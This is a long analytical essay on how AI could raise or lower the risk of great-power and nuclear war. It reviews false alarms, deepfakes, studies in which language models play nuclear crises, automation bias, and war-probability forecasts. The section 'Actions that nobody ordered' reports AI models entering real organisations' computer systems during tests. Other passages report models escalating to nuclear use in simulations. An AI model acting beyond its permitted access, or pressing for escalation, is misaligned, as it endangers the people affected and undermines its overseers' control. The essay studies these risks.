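On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov's job was to pass such warnings to his superiors, but he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

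He later explained that a real American attack would have involved hundreds of missiles, not five. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had not confirmed its warning. He admitted that he had not been certain.

Petrov knew that his warning came from a machine and knew something about its weaknesses. Most readers of the report on the Chinese ship had neither advantage. The false report was also more believable than Petrov's warning. Five missiles made little sense as a first strike, whereas a ship carrying nuclear components to the Middle East would have seemed plausible during a war with Iran. Language models tend to make believable errors because they learn to produce text that resembles what people write.

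Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for the radars before retaliating. American officers dealt with a similar alarm in November 1979, when computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed them data from a training exercise. Fighters took off before the officers established that no missiles were coming. Military organisations have therefore caught some false alarms without depending on one person. But they did so by comparing one source with another that did not share its fault, and this becomes harder if the same AI system processes both.

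### Forgeries, and doubts about real evidence

An enemy or a prankster can also supply false information on purpose, such as a deepfake, which is a realistic AI-generated image, recording or video of something that never happened. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them, and that China has practised ways to "break intelligence" in recent war games.

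False reports could easily fool leaders even before AI. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read an invented news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear destruction. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered that the story was fictitious, and nothing more happened. In March 2022 someone circulated a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was clumsy, and he quickly responded with a real video. Forgeries have become much more convincing since then. Governments usually still have other ways to check whether an attack or a surrender has taken place, so a forgery is most dangerous when leaders believe they must act before they can check.

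The opposite mistake is to dismiss real information as fake. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026)). His command had produced the false report about the Chinese ship a few months earlier.

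Such doubt makes bargaining harder. Rivals already have good reason to disbelieve each other's words, as Fearon showed, so they rely on evidence that is hard to fake. In October 1962 the American ambassador showed the United Nations aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government that did the same today could expect its opponent to reply that AI had made the photographs.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

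Some officials may ask AI for advice as well as facts. The best-known evidence on the advice they might receive comes from Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

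Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had a larger army and 347 warheads. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

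Two rules affected the results. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. When a model chose a nuclear action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, to represent an accident. The opponent saw the action but did not learn that it was accidental.

Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 76 per cent, at least one side escalated to threatening a full-scale nuclear attack. The games reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing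 the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

Press coverage has given the 95 per cent figure two different meanings. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats, alerts and demonstrations, and Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) also describes threats. Payne's paper gives 95 per cent both for games in which both sides signalled this way and for games in which somebody used a weapon.

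Nuclear threats seldom worked. After a nuclear action, the opponent became less aggressive only 25 per cent of the time. Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model, but in games with a deadline it always used them and won three quarters of the time. Payne suspects that training the model to give answers people consider harmless had made it reluctant to escalate without ruling escalation out. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

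### What the games measure

A game gives a model many opportunities to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions in each. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use a weapon in about 47 per cent of games. At 5 per cent the figure would be 80 per cent, and at 10 per cent it would be 96 per cent. The models' decisions were not independent, since each side reacted to the other, but the arithmetic shows that the models could have produced Payne's headline result while rejecting nuclear use nine times out of ten. It also suggests that an adviser leaders consult dozens of times in a crisis needs to be much more reliable than one they consult once.

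*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, asked eight models for single decisions in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the countries involved, added sentences that raised the stakes in some versions, and repeated every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 per cent of their answers, and most of these were threats. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

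The models' advice was inconsistent as well as sometimes aggressive. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect North Korea's weaker position, or just what people have written about the country. Jensen and colleagues note that their design cannot show whether a difference between countries makes strategic sense.

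The language a model reasons in can change its recommendation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against a country that could not retaliate. In one version, where the nuclear power was certain to win without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40 per cent of the English runs but in none of the Japanese runs. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It recommended a strike 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and human lives, which were not in the prompt.

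Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language. Under the rules, launching carried no risk and guaranteed a win, so Touchent's results reflect moral restraint more than deterrence. All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in every one of Touchent's English runs, chose nuclear options in somewhere between 8 and 23 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, and played 40 turns against itself in Payne's experiment without using a nuclear weapon. Calling a model hawkish or peaceful therefore means little without a description of the test.

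Earlier studies had found results similar to Payne's, though neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues repeated the tournament. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run several invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few of the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. AI companies have since replaced the models in both studies and released successors to those Payne tested.

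Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that war games played by language models provide data about the models, not about the people who would make decisions in a war. Military planners hold war games to watch how experienced humans reason under pressure, and they learn much of what they want from the discussion afterwards. A game between two chatbots has no such players, and it leaves out fear, allies, voters and generals who object, all of which can hold a leader back.

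Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they discuss their doubts in private. The published texts that a model learns from therefore contain the threats but leave out the doubts. If Panda and Reddie are right, a model could give a president hawkish advice simply because it takes other governments' public statements literally.

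The experiments are thus poor evidence about how often real crises would end in nuclear war, but they are useful evidence about how chatbots might behave as advisers. An official who asks a chatbot for options should know that its answer may change if he mentions a deadline or asks again.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

Bad advice from a machine is dangerous only if people follow it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that more likely. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor the instruments in a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it missed the problem about four times in ten, while students without an aid missed almost none. Many students with the aid also followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted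 it.

Soldiers can make similar mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had wrongly classified the aircraft as missiles, and its crews had very little time to question the classification.

People's trust in AI advice depends partly on how much they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too heavily, and those who knew most struck a better balance. This is worrying for a military that is introducing AI quickly, because many of its officers will soon know only a little about AI.

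Ignoring a machine can also be fatal. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. Good AI could prevent such errors, and any estimate of AI's net effect on the risk of war should include this benefit.

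Training and accountability help. Skitka and her colleagues found in a later experiment that people made fewer mistakes with an automated aid when they knew they would have to justify their accuracy. But checking takes time, and the 2026 war with Iran showed that there may be little of it. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, according to AI Frontiers, and used AI to track and sort them. That is an average of one target every four minutes. Many people worked on the targets at once, so each may have received more than four minutes of attention, but researching every one carefully would have required an enormous staff.

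Iran also used AI to find ships and helicopters to attack. Schuler reports that Anthropic said in September it had stopped a user linked to Iran who had collected information about American naval forces with its Claude models. An expert interviewed by Euronews expected the United States to go on using chatbots in its operations after its experience in Venezuela and Iran.

### Weapons that react to each other

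Automated weapons could escalate a clash before anyone has time to take or reject advice. If two countries' systems automatically answer each attack with one that is 20 per cent stronger, the violence grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 every time both have responded. After ten exchanges it is about 38 times as intense as at the start. If each response is instead 20 per cent weaker than the attack it answers, the factor is 0.64, and the fighting has almost stopped after ten exchanges.

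In general, if A's system multiplies what it receives by a and B's by b, the clash grows when a × b is greater than 1. Faster weapons leave people less time to notice that a pair of systems is unstable, but they do not by themselves make a stable pair unstable, because this condition does not depend on speed. If each exchange takes a second, leaders have ten seconds to stop the fighting before it becomes 38 times as intense, compared with ten days if each exchange takes a day.

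Financial markets have already had an accident of this type. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 per cent at their lowest point, much of it within minutes, as automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. The decline ended after an exchange's computers paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon recovered most of the loss. Two opposing armies have no similar system that can pause the fighting on both sides, and nobody can reverse the deaths.

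*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020), a RAND report, describes a war game in which human players had widespread autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody intended. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. AI Frontiers adds that rival armies keep their best AI secret, so their systems will probably meet for the first time in a real confrontation. Engineers can test their own side's systems, but they can only guess how the other side's will interact with them.

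Governments can reduce this danger by limiting what a weapon may do without human permission. A country that lets a system shoot down incoming missiles on its own, but not attack the launchers, may lose some battles. However, its leaders will have time to decide whether to strike back. Commanders will find such limits hard to accept if they fear that a faster enemy will destroy their forces.

### Minutes to decide

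Nuclear-armed governments have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm that missiles are coming and choose a response. AI Frontiers argues that newer weapons could leave them with less than ten minutes. Its main examples are boost-glide missiles, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27. These travel no faster than older long-range missiles but can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the defender may detect them later. AI Frontiers attributes some of this manoeuvrability to AI guidance.

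People generally make worse decisions when they have less time. In the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, many of President Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes, which could have led to nuclear war. Kennedy had almost a week before he had to announce a policy, and he chose a naval blockade instead. Petrov's alarm is a closer parallel. If American missiles had been able to reach Moscow in five minutes, his superiors would have had much less time to see whether the radars confirmed the warning.

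The change may be smaller than AI Frontiers suggests. Satellites can detect the heat of a large rocket when it takes off, whether it carries an ordinary warhead or a glider, although a glider's target is harder to predict. During the Cold War, missiles from submarines near the coast could already arrive in around ten minutes. AI might also save time by analysing satellite and radar data faster than people can, provided its users know how often it is wrong.

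A government that is confident its submarines will survive an attack can avoid much of the pressure to act quickly, because it can wait to see whether a weapon explodes and still retaliate. Secure second-strike forces therefore protect against false alarms as well as deliberate attack.

### Actions that nobody ordered

AI systems can also do things their operators did not intend. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In Anthropic's cases the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. No government had ordered these intrusions, and they caused no international crisis.

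The same mistake in a military laboratory could be more serious. If an American model broke into a Chinese command network during a test, Chinese officials would see the intrusion but not the reason for it. The United States could explain that it was an accident, but a deliberate attacker would say the same. A channel between the two countries for reporting AI incidents might let the United States explain sooner, but it would not make the explanation easier to prove.

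Nuclear powers have survived accidents of this kind. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It hit no one, Pakistan did not retaliate, and India admitted the error two days later. The missile carried no warhead and flew alone in peacetime, so Pakistan had good reason to believe it was not under attack. The same accident during a war, or several such accidents at once, would have been much harder to interpret.

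### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

Musk's second scenario was an AI that starts a war by itself. AI Frontiers makes a strong case that no government will give a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons. Such a system would have to resist an enemy who feeds it false data, which AI still does badly, and there has never been a nuclear war for it to learn from. A politician who proposed the idea would face public outrage. Dictators are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order the use of nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 requests from the Chinese military for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

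Armies also have little reason to want such a system for nuclear war. They need AI to repeatedly find small, moving targets, as in the war with Iran. Most targets for nuclear weapons are large and fixed, and planners listed them long in advance.

AI Frontiers extends this argument to advice, saying that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. That is probably true, but a leader can be misled without following a machine's advice or even knowing that he has received any. In the spring of 2026, an American commander received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, not a chatbot's advice, and stopping the ship was a reasonable decision given what it said. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have promised in some form to keep humans in control of the weapons' use, but language models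 may still influence the assessments and options that those humans see.

Confidence in his own judgement also does little to protect a leader from an adviser who agrees with him. A leader who already favours an attack may ask an AI for supporting arguments and receive a long, well-written list. His generals might have raised objections, but he may consult them less if the AI is faster and its answers support his view more often.

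AI Frontiers accepts much of this. It lists false information, self-deception and overconfidence among the ways AI makes a war between humans more likely, and recommends teaching political and military leaders more about AI's weaknesses. Its argument that no machine will have the power to launch is a good answer to Musk's second scenario. But the danger from bad advice depends more on whether the officials who brief a president can trace each claim to its source and have time to do so.

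## How likely a world war is, and how much AI adds

Each of RAND's six pathways from AI to war could be possible but very unlikely. Several groups have estimated the chance of a world war or a nuclear war, but hardly anyone has tried to work out how much of that chance comes from AI.

### What strategists and forecasters expect

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveys strategists every year. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 447 people from 72 countries, and more than 40 per cent expected a world war within ten years, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2036*, 2026). Of those who did, 43 per cent thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25 per cent in Eastern Europe and 13 per cent in the Middle East. The share expecting a world war was also 40 per cent in *Welcome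 to 2035* (2025), the first edition to ask about one.

The 40 per cent is the share of strategists who said they expected a world war, not the average probability they gave it. Strategists would have reason to say yes if they thought a war more likely than not, so the average could be well below or above 40 per cent. If those who said yes put the chance at 55 per cent and the others put it at 5, the average is 25 per cent. If the two groups instead put it at 90 and 40 per cent, the average is 60.

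Only 22 per cent of the same people expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, down from 48 per cent a year earlier. At least 18 per cent must therefore have expected a war among great powers in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Such a war is possible, but the United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, so it is surprising that expectations of nuclear use halved while expectations of a world war stayed the same.

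The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045 (Williams, Karger and colleagues, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024). The median answer was 5 per cent among 110 nuclear experts, 10 per cent among 401 members of the American public, and 1 per cent among 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

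The study also covered fighting between great powers by 2030. The median expert saw a 10 per cent chance of fighting between the United States and China that killed 500 people, and a 5 per cent chance of the same between the United States and Russia. The superforecasters' figures were 6 and 1.8 per cent. If the United States and Russia did fight, the median expert would triple the estimate for a nuclear catastrophe, from 5 per cent to about 15. Most experts therefore thought that even such a war would probably not lead to nuclear weapons killing 10 million people.

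*Great power conflict*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a higher estimate of about a one in three chance of a new great-power war in the next thirty years or so. But it says such a war would probably be smaller than the Second World War.

The figures are easier to compare as yearly chances. If the total chance over n years is P, and the chance is the same each year, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). A one-in-three chance over thirty years comes to 1 − (2/3)^(1/30), or about 1.3 per cent a year. The table includes three older surveys that Williams and colleagues collected.

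| Who answered | Event | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 0.2% |
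| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 80,000 Hours' author | A great-power war within about thirty years | 33% | 1.3% |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement about how likely a world war is arises because people are estimating the likelihood of different events. A single nuclear explosion in a war is more likely than the death of 10 million people, because killing that many requires strikes on large cities. A great-power war is also more likely than a world war, because it may stay in one region.

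Experts and superforecasters disagree even when they answer the same question. Participants with high estimates pointed to new military technology, false information, the decline of arms control and wars involving nuclear powers. Those with low estimates pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that most leaders want to avoid catastrophe. Experts may also lean towards high estimates because people who think nuclear war is a serious danger are more likely to study it for a living.

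Superforecasters have the better record, but they earned it mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two. Anyone's skill at forecasting rare disasters decades ahead is much harder to test. The security experts of 2005 gave a nuclear attack a 20 per cent chance within ten years. None happened, but a correct 20 per cent estimate would still leave an 80 per cent chance of no attack. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus can score their users on hundreds of elections and economic figures, but a question about a world war by 2045 will have only one result.

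The difference between 1 and 5 per cent can matter a great deal to a government. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the advice President Kennedy received during the Cuban missile crisis. The hawks wanted the option most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at "a small risk of disaster", while the doves wanted the one least likely to lead to a nuclear catastrophe. A president choosing between them would need to know how small the risk was.

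### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is better known than any of these surveys. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who worked on the first atomic bombs, has used it since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 its board set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. AI Frontiers notes that fear of AI in nuclear decision-making was part of the reason, and that the clock stood at 12 minutes soon after the Cuban missile crisis.

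The clock does not give a probability, which would need a defined event and a period of time. Midnight can stand for nuclear war, climate change, an engineered disease or several of these together, and the board does not say by when. No rule converts seconds into percentages either. The 12-minute setting was about eight and a half times as far from midnight as the present one, but nobody on the board has claimed that the danger is now eight and a half times as great.

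The clock also moves too slowly to follow a crisis. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout October 1962 because the Cuban missile crisis was over before anyone could meet to change it. In 1963 it moved back to twelve minutes after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests. The clock is best read as a warning from well-informed people about the general direction of events.

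### AI's share of the risk

None of these estimates separates the risk that AI adds from the risk that would exist without it. The Atlantic Council's respondents did not seem to regard AI as the main danger. Over the next decade, 56 per cent expected it to have a good effect on world affairs and 32 per cent a bad one. Most of the places where they expected a world war to start are the subject of old territorial disputes. Asked about the biggest threat to global prosperity, 30 per cent named war between major powers, the most common answer, while only 14 per cent named job losses and disruption from new technology, up from 6 per cent a year earlier.

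The closest thing to a measurement of how much AI adds to the risk comes from Williams and colleagues, who asked participants how much each of six policies would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. For one of these, an assessment of the risks of AI, the median expert estimated a 20 per cent reduction and the median superforecaster 7 per cent. If a policy concerned only with AI could remove a fifth of the risk, AI must account for at least a fifth of it.

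This inference is shaky. People may have lowered their forecasts partly because governments that agreed to such a policy would probably be on better terms already. The question also covered only nuclear catastrophe, which leaves out a world war fought with other weapons. And the reductions were small in absolute terms, at half a percentage point (one chance in 200 by 2045) for the median expert and 0.04 points (one in 2,500) for the median superforecaster.

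Participants also seem to have doubted that AI would cause a nuclear war by exposing a rival's submarines. The median participant would not have changed their forecast on learning that submarines had become easier to detect.

### How a small war draws in great powers

Most research on AI and war starts with two great powers already in confrontation. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, start with smaller wars, including civil wars and proxy wars, in which outside powers support opposing sides without fighting each other. Their model multiplies four quantities:

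great-power wars = N × i × e × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of smaller wars, i is the share of those wars in which great powers become involved on opposing sides, e is the share of those that lead to a dangerous confrontation, and d is the share of confrontations that leaders defuse.

Kempkey and colleagues do not put numbers in the formula, but made-up ones show how it works. Suppose there are 50 smaller wars in a decade, great powers take opposing sides in 20 per cent of them, 10 per cent of those lead to a confrontation, and leaders calm 95 per cent of confrontations. The chance of a great-power war is then 50 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.05, or roughly 5 per cent. If great powers take opposing sides in 25 per cent of the smaller wars instead, the chance rises by a quarter, but if leaders calm only 90 per cent of confrontations, it doubles. A small loss of skill in managing crises can therefore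 raise the risk of war more than a similar rise in the number of crises.

In 2024 there were 61 active armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues think it "somewhat likely" that AI will increase the number of these smaller wars. Cheap drones already give armed groups and weak states abilities that only major powers used to have. Software for surveillance and censorship may also keep dictators in power, and other research has found that dictators who rule without strong institutions start more disputes.

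They consider it likely that great powers will join wars more often, because AI should make it cheaper to support one side in secret. Most of their evidence is about current alignments, not AI. At least six foreign states supply the sides in Sudan's civil war, and a clash over a reef in the South China Sea could oblige the United States to defend the Philippines. They also write that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power backers for the first time, but in the 1971 war the Soviet Union supported India while the United States and China favoured Pakistan. Soviet warships followed an American aircraft carrier into the Indian Ocean, but the war ended within two weeks without a clash between the great powers.

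*How often involvement becomes dangerous.* They also expect involvement to become dangerous more often. An autonomous weapon might mistake a great power's aircraft for a local enemy's, and fast systems leave less time to correct the error. No such incident has yet brought two great powers into confrontation, so they use the Cold War to show how much pressure already existed. Between 1977 and 1984 American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, almost three a week. In 58 cases where a great power had promised to defend an ally, an adversary escalated anyway 41 per cent of the time. Neither figure is strong evidence about proxy wars in particular, because officers dismissed the false alarms and an attack on an ally often stayed a local war.

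Kempkey and colleagues think it somewhat likely that leaders will get worse at calming crises, mainly because forged evidence will make it harder for rivals to agree on what has happened. They say Cold War crises ended peacefully because the American and Soviet governments were in direct contact, had hours to decide, could restrain the forces they supported, and shared an understanding of what might lead to nuclear war. They accept that AI could also give earlier warning and help manage crises, which might cancel out the damage.

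The greatest difficulty for the argument is that none of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War became a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the danger was high and leaders managed it well. The record alone neither proves this nor rules it out. If each of 40 proxy wars had carried a 2 per cent chance of a superpower war, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been 45 per cent. With a 10 per cent risk in each, it would have been less than 2 per cent.

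Secrecy may have helped in the Korean War, when Soviet pilots fought American ones and both governments kept quiet about it, which made it easier not to respond. If AI lets great powers intervene more secretly, it could raise i and lower e at the same time. This possibility, which Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge, means the four quantities cannot safely be treated as separate.

Small wars can also do harm without growing into larger ones. In Ukraine, both armies have developed drones that recognise targets by themselves, and one Ukrainian system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from the fighting. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that such wars speed up military AI, but much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely. So far, cheap drones have caused heavy losses in tank attacks, which favours the defender.

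Even when they call an effect likely, they mean only that it will probably go in that direction, and they say the increase may be small. They use a British government scale on which "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent, although "somewhat likely" is not one of its terms. Such a scale is useful because a 2018 survey cited by Williams and colleagues found that readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

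The model ends with a war between great powers, which would still have to spread to become a world war. One way is for regional wars to merge. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and Germany in Europe since 1939. In December 1941 Japan attacked American and British territory in the Pacific, including Pearl Harbor, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later. A similar merger might begin today if Russia attacked a NATO country while American forces were busy defending Taiwan.

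### RAND's reasons for doubt

Burdette and his colleagues at RAND give three main reasons why AI probably won't directly cause the next big war: leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and further protection comes from institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures. None of these reasons depends on AI being weak, so the argument does not fail if the technology improves faster than expected.

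*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that war is so competitive, and enemies adapt so quickly, that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily against a great power. Governments that understood this would have less reason to race for advanced AI or to attack a rival that was ahead.

The events of 2026 mostly support the first of RAND's reasons. The United States fought a large war against Iran, which has close ties with Russia and China, but neither joined the fighting. When a chatbot's error sent American forces towards a Chinese ship, officials called off the boarding.

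Human oversight worked less well. Officials stopped the boarding only after aircraft had taken off, and three AI companies found that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. People regained control each time but were slow to notice that something had gone wrong.

The institutions around nuclear weapons have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars. If leaders come to believe they can use small nuclear weapons without starting a general nuclear war, RAND's second reason becomes somewhat weaker.

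A year without a great-power war is weak evidence about the yearly risk, because such a year had a 99 per cent chance of happening if the risk was 1 per cent and a 95 per cent chance if it was 5 per cent. RAND's conclusion also does not rule out that AI could make a war more likely without starting one directly, for example by worsening a quarrel over Taiwan.

### How AI could make war less likely

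AI could prevent some wars by giving leaders better information. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that AI is useful for mapping the ways a crisis might develop, and that it shouldn't be judged on whether it predicts which one will happen. Human staff usually have time to examine a handful of scenarios, while AI could examine millions. A president might then see that a limited strike often leads to a wider war, even if nobody can predict whether this one will.

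In the bargaining model, better estimates help when both sides are too hopeful. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, two states that each expect a 65 per cent chance of winning cannot settle. If more accurate analysis lowers both estimates to 55 per cent, each side values war at 45 and they can agree on a division. But each government would give its AI its own secret information, so the two systems might disagree for the same reasons as the two general staffs. Better estimates would also not solve a commitment problem, and could make it worse by showing a declining state how fast it was losing ground.

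Prediction could also make surprise attacks harder. *AI prediction services and risks of war*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, expects AI forecasting to favour defenders for the next five to fifteen years, for instance through early warning. An attacker who cannot count on surprise has less to gain. However, warning does not always prevent war. In the winter of 2021–22, American intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, and the US government said so publicly. Russia invaded anyway, although the warnings helped other countries respond quickly.

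AI may make it easier to monitor agreements on weapons. In 2021 American researchers found more than 100 new missile silos in the Chinese desert by searching commercial satellite pictures. Software could search a whole country this way every week. A government has less reason to fear signing an agreement if it knows it will notice cheating early enough to respond while the other side's advantage is still small. But satellites are much better at finding silos than at finding software, so such monitoring would help more with nuclear treaties than with limits on AI itself.

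AI could also catch some human and technical errors. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* notes that a country could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in its own nuclear systems before an enemy exploited them. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that regular reviews of this type, with or without AI, would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent. The superforecasters said 10 per cent, partly because such reviews address accidents but do little to prevent a deliberate attack. Both groups rated only one of the six policies higher, a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states.

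In the most hopeful case, AI will make countries so much richer that they have less to fight over. Some 64 per cent of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected a war at least partly over fresh water within ten years. If AI made energy cheaper, removing salt from seawater would cost less, and countries would have less reason to fight over rivers. Richer countries also have more to lose from a war, so they would accept a wider range of settlements to avoid one, provided the disputed territory had not become more valuable to them too.

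Growth would do less to settle the disputes most likely to involve great powers. China's claim to Taiwan is mainly about sovereignty, and more food, water or energy would not resolve it. A richer country can also buy more weapons. If AI enriched one great power much faster than the others, its rivals might fear losing power, a fear that has led to preventive wars in the past. The effect on peace therefore depends on how widely the gains spread as well as how large they are.

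## Government talks on AI, and the case for them

When nuclear experts and superforecasters compared six policies for preventing a nuclear catastrophe, both groups expected a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states to reduce the risk most. Supporters of international talks on AI hope for similar benefits. They argue that talks can help governments correct false beliefs, warn each other of accidents, find shared interests and prepare binding agreements. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, and the UN opened a wider forum.

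### Who wants dialogue, and what they expect from it

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council in September 2025 that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". In Geneva in July 2026, he called for a global system for governing AI and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" the future, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026). To vibe-code is to have an AI write software without checking its work closely.

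In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV criticised leaders who leave decisions about life and death to machines, and recommended diplomacy, mediation and international law. Nobel laureates and nuclear experts who met in Chicago in July 2025 asked the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, and all nuclear powers to keep meaningful human control over their weapons. These appeals are mostly about human responsibility, and give little detail on how talks between rivals would prevent a war.

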